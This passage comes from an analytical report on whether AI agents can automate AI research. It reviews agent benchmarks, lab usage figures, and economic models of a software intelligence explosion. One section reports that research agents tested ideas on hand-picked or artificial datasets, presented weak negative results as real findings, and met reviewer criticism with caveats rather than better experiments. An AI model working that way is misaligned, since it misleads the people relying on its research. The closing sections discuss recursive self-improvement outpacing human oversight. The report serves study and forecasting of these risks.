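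Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who had written the two original papers then reviewed the agents' work.

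The two papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Originality was among their better scores, at 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents had done all the engineering without help, understood the questions, and proposed directions much like those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as real findings.

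Both agents also dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with time left and more than half of the model budget unspent. Dozens of AI-written reviews had pointed out many of the problems that the original authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than designing better experiments.

The reviewers, who had done the original research, knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues chose them anyway because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. The original researchers had also spent months on the same questions, so they could better judge whether the agents had made progress.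 To check whether the agents' software caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software, and nearly all the same failures occurred.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the three tests.

| | TasteVal | InnovationEval | Unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Improve the score on a set problem | Invent a better training technique | Answer an open question |
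| Feedback | Quick, reliable score | Scores that vary between runs | Reviews of draft papers |
| Resources per attempt | 40 H100-hours | 3,000 GPU-hours | Six days and $3,000, plus GPU credit |
| Human standard | Best expert attempt under the same limits | A successful published method | A top conference paper |
| Result | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient | GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human gain, Fable 5 did not improve | 2/6 and 1/6 |

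Differences between the models do not explain the disagreement. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84, so it was already close to the best experts. The same model was behind both rejected papers.

The design of the tasks explains this better. In TasteVal, the researchers have already chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success. A poor idea usually gets a poor score within hours, and the model can move on to another. Someone developing a new method may have to continue through many failed experiments before it works, so abandoning an idea after a few bad results, as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO, can be a mistake. On the open questions, the agents also had to decide what evidence would be convincing, and they set their standard too low.

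Prime Intellect, an AI company, observed a similar pattern when it tested agents on an optimisation task without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

An ordinary architecture search is much closer to TasteVal than to the other two tests, because people have already defined the search space and the score. The good results on TasteVal are therefore relevant to ranking architectures, but they are much weaker evidence that a model could invent something as new as the Transformer was in 2017.

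The standard of comparison also matters, because only TasteVal put people and models under the same limits. The other two tests gave models a few days or a fixed amount of computing and compared their results with finished human research, which had an advantage because it had already succeeded.

Newer models may do better on open-ended work, but their benchmark scores are not a reliable way to tell. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

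### OpenAI's internal records

AI companies can also observe how agents perform in everyday research. In November 2026, OpenAI published new figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

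The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that runs finished models for users. Like the early forecasts described above, monitoring involves reading the results of an unfinished run. But noticing that a run has crashed doesn't require an agent to predict which of two working runs will do better.

OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains more about how the company measures this. An AI agent reviewed researchers' sessions and judged whether each task had succeeded. The figures exclude cases where the agent was unsure. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have taken. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

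OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents and may have learned which ones agents do well, so better agents may not explain all of the rise in success. Suppose that monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks and serving code the other 80%. At the October success rates, the overall rate would be 36%. If the two types later made up half each, it would be 52%, even though the agents had not improved at either. Such a shift is plausible, because OpenAI found that monitoring was one of the activities that grew notably between January and August. Researchers may also have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the figures would understate the progress.

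Other records measure how much work the agents do rather than how useful it is. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, but this figure includes time agents spent on failed work. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level yet in August, though OpenAI points out that its computing capacity had grown a lot too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers now use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day.

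High-level planning accounted for a tiny share of the text the agents produced. People still set the research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue and which results to scale up. The records are therefore good evidence that agents do a lot of the work of running experiments, but much weaker evidence that they can choose the direction of research.

### Figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

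Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published figures more directly relevant to choosing the next experiment. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post on Anthropic's results, describes a comparison based on real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step was judged better than the researcher's own in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. A result of 50% would mean that the model chose next steps about as well as the researchers. However, judging which step looks better gives weaker evidence than running both and comparing the results. The outcome also depends on which moments the comparison includes, since a model can more easily do better when the researcher was about to make a mistake.

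According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also said that people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in such work. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's account, because a research project involves many small decisions, such as which setting to try next, and a few large ones. A person who makes only the large ones may make 5% of the decisions and still determine most of the outcome.

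Choosing between whole research proposals is a different skill. Anthropic tested it with TASTE, which is separate from TasteVal and contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. The correct answers are based on the preferences of experienced researchers, and other human researchers agree with them only about 77% of the time. A perfect score would therefore mean matching a particular group's taste, which is different from predicting which experiment would work.

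METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, has assessed Anthropic's overall progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. An outside assessment is more convincing than a company's own impression, but dividing the credit between AI, extra computing power and human ideas still requires judgement, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

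Google DeepMind does not appear to have published comparable success rates for its own research tasks.

A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, which were randomly assigned. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, researchers' choice of tasks cannot explain the difference. But the pilot covered only one optimisation task, and it compared two AI models, so it does not show how much either would help compared with working without AI.

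### What the records say about architecture

None of the published laboratory figures measures architecture choice separately from other research decisions. OpenAI sorts agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and architecture choice could fall under several of them. TasteVal is not much more specific. Its eight tasks are secret, to keep the answers out of models' training data. In the one sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published, which is not one of the eight, the architecture is fixed and the goal is to select better training data.

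A laboratory could fill this gap with records it probably already has. Before each test of an architecture change, it could save the researcher's and a language model's rankings of the available options. It would then need to test some options that each had rejected, because otherwise it would have results only for changes that somebody had expected to work.

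## Economic models of faster AI research

A language model that chooses experiments well saves training runs, but running experiments is only part of research. How much this speeds up AI development depends on what share of the work those runs made up, and on whether faster progress produces AI systems that are better at research and so speed up the next round. Economists who model this feedback disagree about whether more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. A good proxy for experiments could help it do so by replacing some training runs.

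### What a filter does to the pace

Suppose that experiments take up a share *f* of research time, and that a filter (a predictor that rejects weak candidates before they run) divides the number of runs by *k*. The rest of the work takes as long as before, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

If experiments take up half of research time and the filter cuts the number of runs to a sixth, the total time falls to 1/2 + 1/12, or 58%, of what it was, so research goes 1.7 times as fast. The table gives the speed-up for other cases.

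| Time spent on experiments | Half the runs | A third of the runs | A sixth of the runs | No runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 10.00 |

The earlier formula gives roughly a sixfold cut in runs, compared with random choice, for a predictor with a correlation of 0.7 and 16 candidates. But researchers already choose better than random. Under the same assumptions, a researcher whose own ranking has a correlation of 0.5 does about as well by running their two favourite candidates as by running the predictor's first choice. The filter then only halves the number of runs, and if experiments take up half of research time, the overall speed-up is 1.3.

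The formula also assumes that experiments run one after another. If a laboratory runs 16 experiments at once, they take no longer than one would, so filtering some out frees processors but doesn't save time. The laboratory can use those processors for other experiments, though these are likely to be less promising than the ones it would have run anyway.

If computing power is the main constraint, *f* should be the share of research and development compute that goes to experiments. Published figures for this share differ widely, even for a single company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) relies on a press report that OpenAI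 spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute that year, which makes the research share 25%. With a sixfold filter, the same compute would go 4 times as far under the first figure and 1.26 times as far under the second. The two sources probably draw the line between research and training differently.

Even a filter that predicts scores perfectly cannot replace the final run, because that run produces the weights of the model the company will release. Companies will also want to confirm that a change works at nearly full size before they commit to it. If final runs took 10% of the compute and these confirmations took another 30%, a filter that cut the remaining 60% sixfold would make the compute go twice as far. It would go four times as far if the filter could cut the confirmations sixfold too.

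### When progress speeds itself up

A filter of fixed quality speeds up research once. Feedback models describe what happens when each improvement also makes the next one easier to find. Most of them start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general:

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *Ȧ* is how fast it improves, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because adding researchers leads to some duplicated work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ*R*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>. Each time efficiency doubles, research effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2<sup>β/λ</sup> to keep the growth rate constant.

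Economists usually use the inverse ratio, *r* = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of processors. When efficiency doubles, the same processors can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. If *r* is greater than 1, the doubled effort is more than enough to maintain the pace of progress, so progress accelerates.

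In the next table, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| *r* | Effort needed to keep the pace after a doubling | Length of the next three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 24, 48 and 96 months |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 8.5, 6.0 and 4.2 months |

With an *r* of 2, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before then.

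### The case for acceleration

The research organisation Forethought has made the best-known case that *r* could be high enough. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates without additional hardware. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* then simulated one, using assumptions about the initial speed-up from automated researchers, the value of *r*, the diminishing returns to adding researchers in parallel, and how far software is from its limits.

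*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the published estimates of *r*. Eth and Davidson put it between 1 and 4. The central estimates from historical data are 1.89 for language models, 1.26 and 1.2 for computer vision, and 0.83 for computer chess. Most are above 1, but three of the five ranges extend below it.

Tadepalli objects that the basic equation implies enough weak researchers could replace a strong one. If it were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's leading figures. The alternative model separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough, because the tasks that still need people limit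 progress if only efficiency improves, and the same processors have to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

Each part has its own version of *r*. For efficiency, it is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07$$

These logarithmic rates mean that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. For capability, Tadepalli used the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete and got 3.45. With a value of 1.07 and a λ of 1, each doubling would take only 4% less time than the one before. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli notes that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges are rough.

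The model cannot represent an acceleration driven by superhuman judgement, a limitation that matters for experiment selection. If AI chose research directions better than any human, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at one task.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback is already strong enough if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the return to research effort, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to software efficiency. They estimate the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive.

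Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from little or no measurable benefit to a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain, and even the fourfold figure is probably too high. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is growing, so an average over the whole period may understate the current effect. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

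Faster progress alone does not show that this feedback is occurring. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The speedup came before AI agents did much research, and roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

### The case that compute is the bottleneck

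The main objection is that AI researchers still need processors to test their ideas, and adding researchers does not add processors. How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace one input with another. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

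Economists often describe this with the following formula, written here with equal weights:

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is compute for experiments and *L* is the amount of thinking by people and AI, with both inputs set to 1 today. If ρ is negative, the term *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so *F* can never exceed 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup> times *K*. For a ρ of −0.2, the limit is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times *K*. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives about the same figure, a 30-fold speed-up from an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI.

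That ceiling is very sensitive to σ. A ρ of −0.2 corresponds to a σ of 0.83. With a σ of 0.61, which Tadepalli uses for the substitution between research tasks, the ceiling is only 3, and with 0.5 it is 2. Progress can still be dramatic below a ceiling. At 30 times the current pace, a year of software progress would take about 12 days.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They compared how much research compute each company had per employee with how expensive staff were relative to compute. Compute became much cheaper over this period, and companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes.

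But the largest models also grew, so an experiment near their size took more compute each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured research compute by the number of such experiments it could run. The price of one experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate of σ became −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

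Whether an explosion is plausible depends on which of these results is right. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires *r* to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate only if new ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the data cannot show how companies trade experiments against staff. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated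 compute prices differently.

Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive, and Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. The most direct test would be for a laboratory to randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour. Asking research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

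### How a proxy bears on the dispute

A language model that predicts experimental results substitutes thinking for compute. Whitfill and Wu's second model already has a place for this. It gives the number of useful large experiments as

$$E = x \cdot \frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

where *x* is the benefit of learning from something smaller than a full experiment. If results at a thousandth of the full size carried over perfectly, *x* would be 1,000. A filter has the same effect, because it gets more out of each experiment that a laboratory runs. In the formula with the ceiling, a filter that makes each unit of experimental compute six times as useful raises the maximum sixfold, from 32 to 192 or from 3 to 18.

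However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed *x* does not change whether progress eventually explodes. For that, the filter must keep improving along with the AI. Suppose that *x* grows in proportion to *A*<sup>ψ</sup> and that extra researchers are useless without experiments. Putting this into Jones's equation in place of research effort gives a growth rate proportional to *A*<sup>λψ−β</sup>, so progress accelerates only if

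$$r\psi > 1.$$

With an *r* of 1.2, ψ would have to be above 0.83, which means the filter would have to become at least 1.8 times as useful each time AI software became twice as efficient.

A filter seems unlikely to keep that up for long. A correlation cannot exceed 1, and even a perfect ranking of 16 candidates saves only 15 of the 16 runs. Larger pools of ideas raise this limit, but with diminishing returns. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is less than twice as far above the average as the best of 16. A large and lasting effect would also require better ideas.

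The predictions also have to stay accurate as research progresses. LM2LM's predictor, for example, needed new records from real runs to remain useful. If research moves into unfamiliar designs, the old records become less relevant and the laboratory has to spend more on new ones.

The most likely result is therefore what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, a period of faster progress that ends when another part of the work becomes the bottleneck. They expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in improving architectures. A reliable proxy would be most valuable for architecture work.

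In a test by METR, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors' early gains cost more, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. More thinking by the agents therefore seems to have been a poor substitute for the human contributors' work.

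### How much of the progress came from architecture

The value of *r* depends on how fast software efficiency has been improving, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The table's last column shows each growth rate divided by Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, only gains that are the same at every scale | 1.1 times | 0.1 |
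| Pretraining, reconstructed from individual innovations | 2.1 times | 0.9 |
| Pretraining, from published models | 2.8 times | 1.2 |
| Running a model of fixed quality, from prices | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| All of model development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.5 |
| All of model development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.7 |

Depending on which row of the table is right, automated research would either fizzle out or accelerate rapidly. The highest figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a different method that places models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty. They estimated larger efficiency gains than earlier work had, but their results were broadly consistent with it. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove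 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations that made language models more efficient to train. They started from an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and measured how much compute each one saved at the same level of performance.

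Most changes to the Transformer, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, saved less than half the compute. The gains from all the individual changes, including the move to the Transformer itself, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient. A filter that scores each change separately would also exaggerate their total benefit.

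The move to the Transformer was different because its advantage grew with scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the standard earlier architecture, at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else counted adds a factor of 2.6. The product of the three is about 3,400, and the original estimate is 6.5 times as large.

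On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of this reconstructed progress. Architecture has therefore mattered a great deal, but mostly through one rare invention. The changes most like the options in an architecture search contributed little, and a search among LSTM variants would never have found the Transformer. The 72% share is uncertain because the figures for 2023 are extrapolated very far from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also left out improvements in training data, which some researchers consider the main source of progress.

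The growing advantage is a problem for any proxy based on small experiments. An architecture that excels at full size may look ordinary in a small test, or worse than its rivals, and a filter trained on such tests would learn to reject it. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, similarly reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that is generally true, a fixed supply of compute would limit automated research even if its predictions about small models were excellent.

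Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that researchers may have found so many methods that favour large models because companies kept building larger ones. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do, though nobody knows how much they would find.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. These models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A feedback model that used the 63% figure would predict continuing progress, even though the series contains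 no new ideas.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a probability of at least 60% that AI research without human involvement will happen by the end of 2028, meaning that a system could plausibly build its own successor (Clark, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that Clark puts the chance at 30% for 2027 and that his argument rests mainly on benchmark trends. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

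These dates are for automation, which may not bring lasting acceleration. In the feedback models, research could become fully automated, speed up at first and then slow down because *r* is below 1 or experiments are scarce. Forecasters asked about acceleration itself have been more doubtful. In an August 2025 survey by METR, experts gave a median probability of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The survey is more than a year old, and AI agents have improved greatly since.

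Benchmark trends are good evidence that AI will take over more of the routine work of research, but weaker evidence about invention, where the agents in Epoch AI's test did poorly. Clark accepts that invention could be the obstacle. ForkLog quotes Clark as saying that if automated research has not arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach probably has some deficiency that only human invention can overcome.

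Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* makes a more general sceptical argument, predicting that AI will become reliable at a great many tasks while the systems around it remain under largely the same constraints. This fits the speed-up formula. If experiments took half of the research time, making them instant would only double the pace. Cunningham and colleagues add political limits, such as local opposition, which stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

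Clark calls the forecast reluctant and doubts that society is ready for the changes it implies. The safety concern is that AI systems could develop too fast for their human supervisors to follow. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that a sudden rise in capability would leave less time to set up safeguards against misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. They think laws and regulators could fall behind, and a small technical lead could become a large difference in power between companies or countries.

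Tadepalli's model suggests that slowing the growth of efficiency until *r*<sub>E</sub> is no higher than 1 would prevent an explosion. At the central estimate of 1.07, a reduction of about 6% would be enough. But the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator could not tell whether the reduction needed was zero or more than half. Better architectures that cost less to run would raise *r*<sub>E</sub>, so such a policy would also have to cover the results of automated architecture search.
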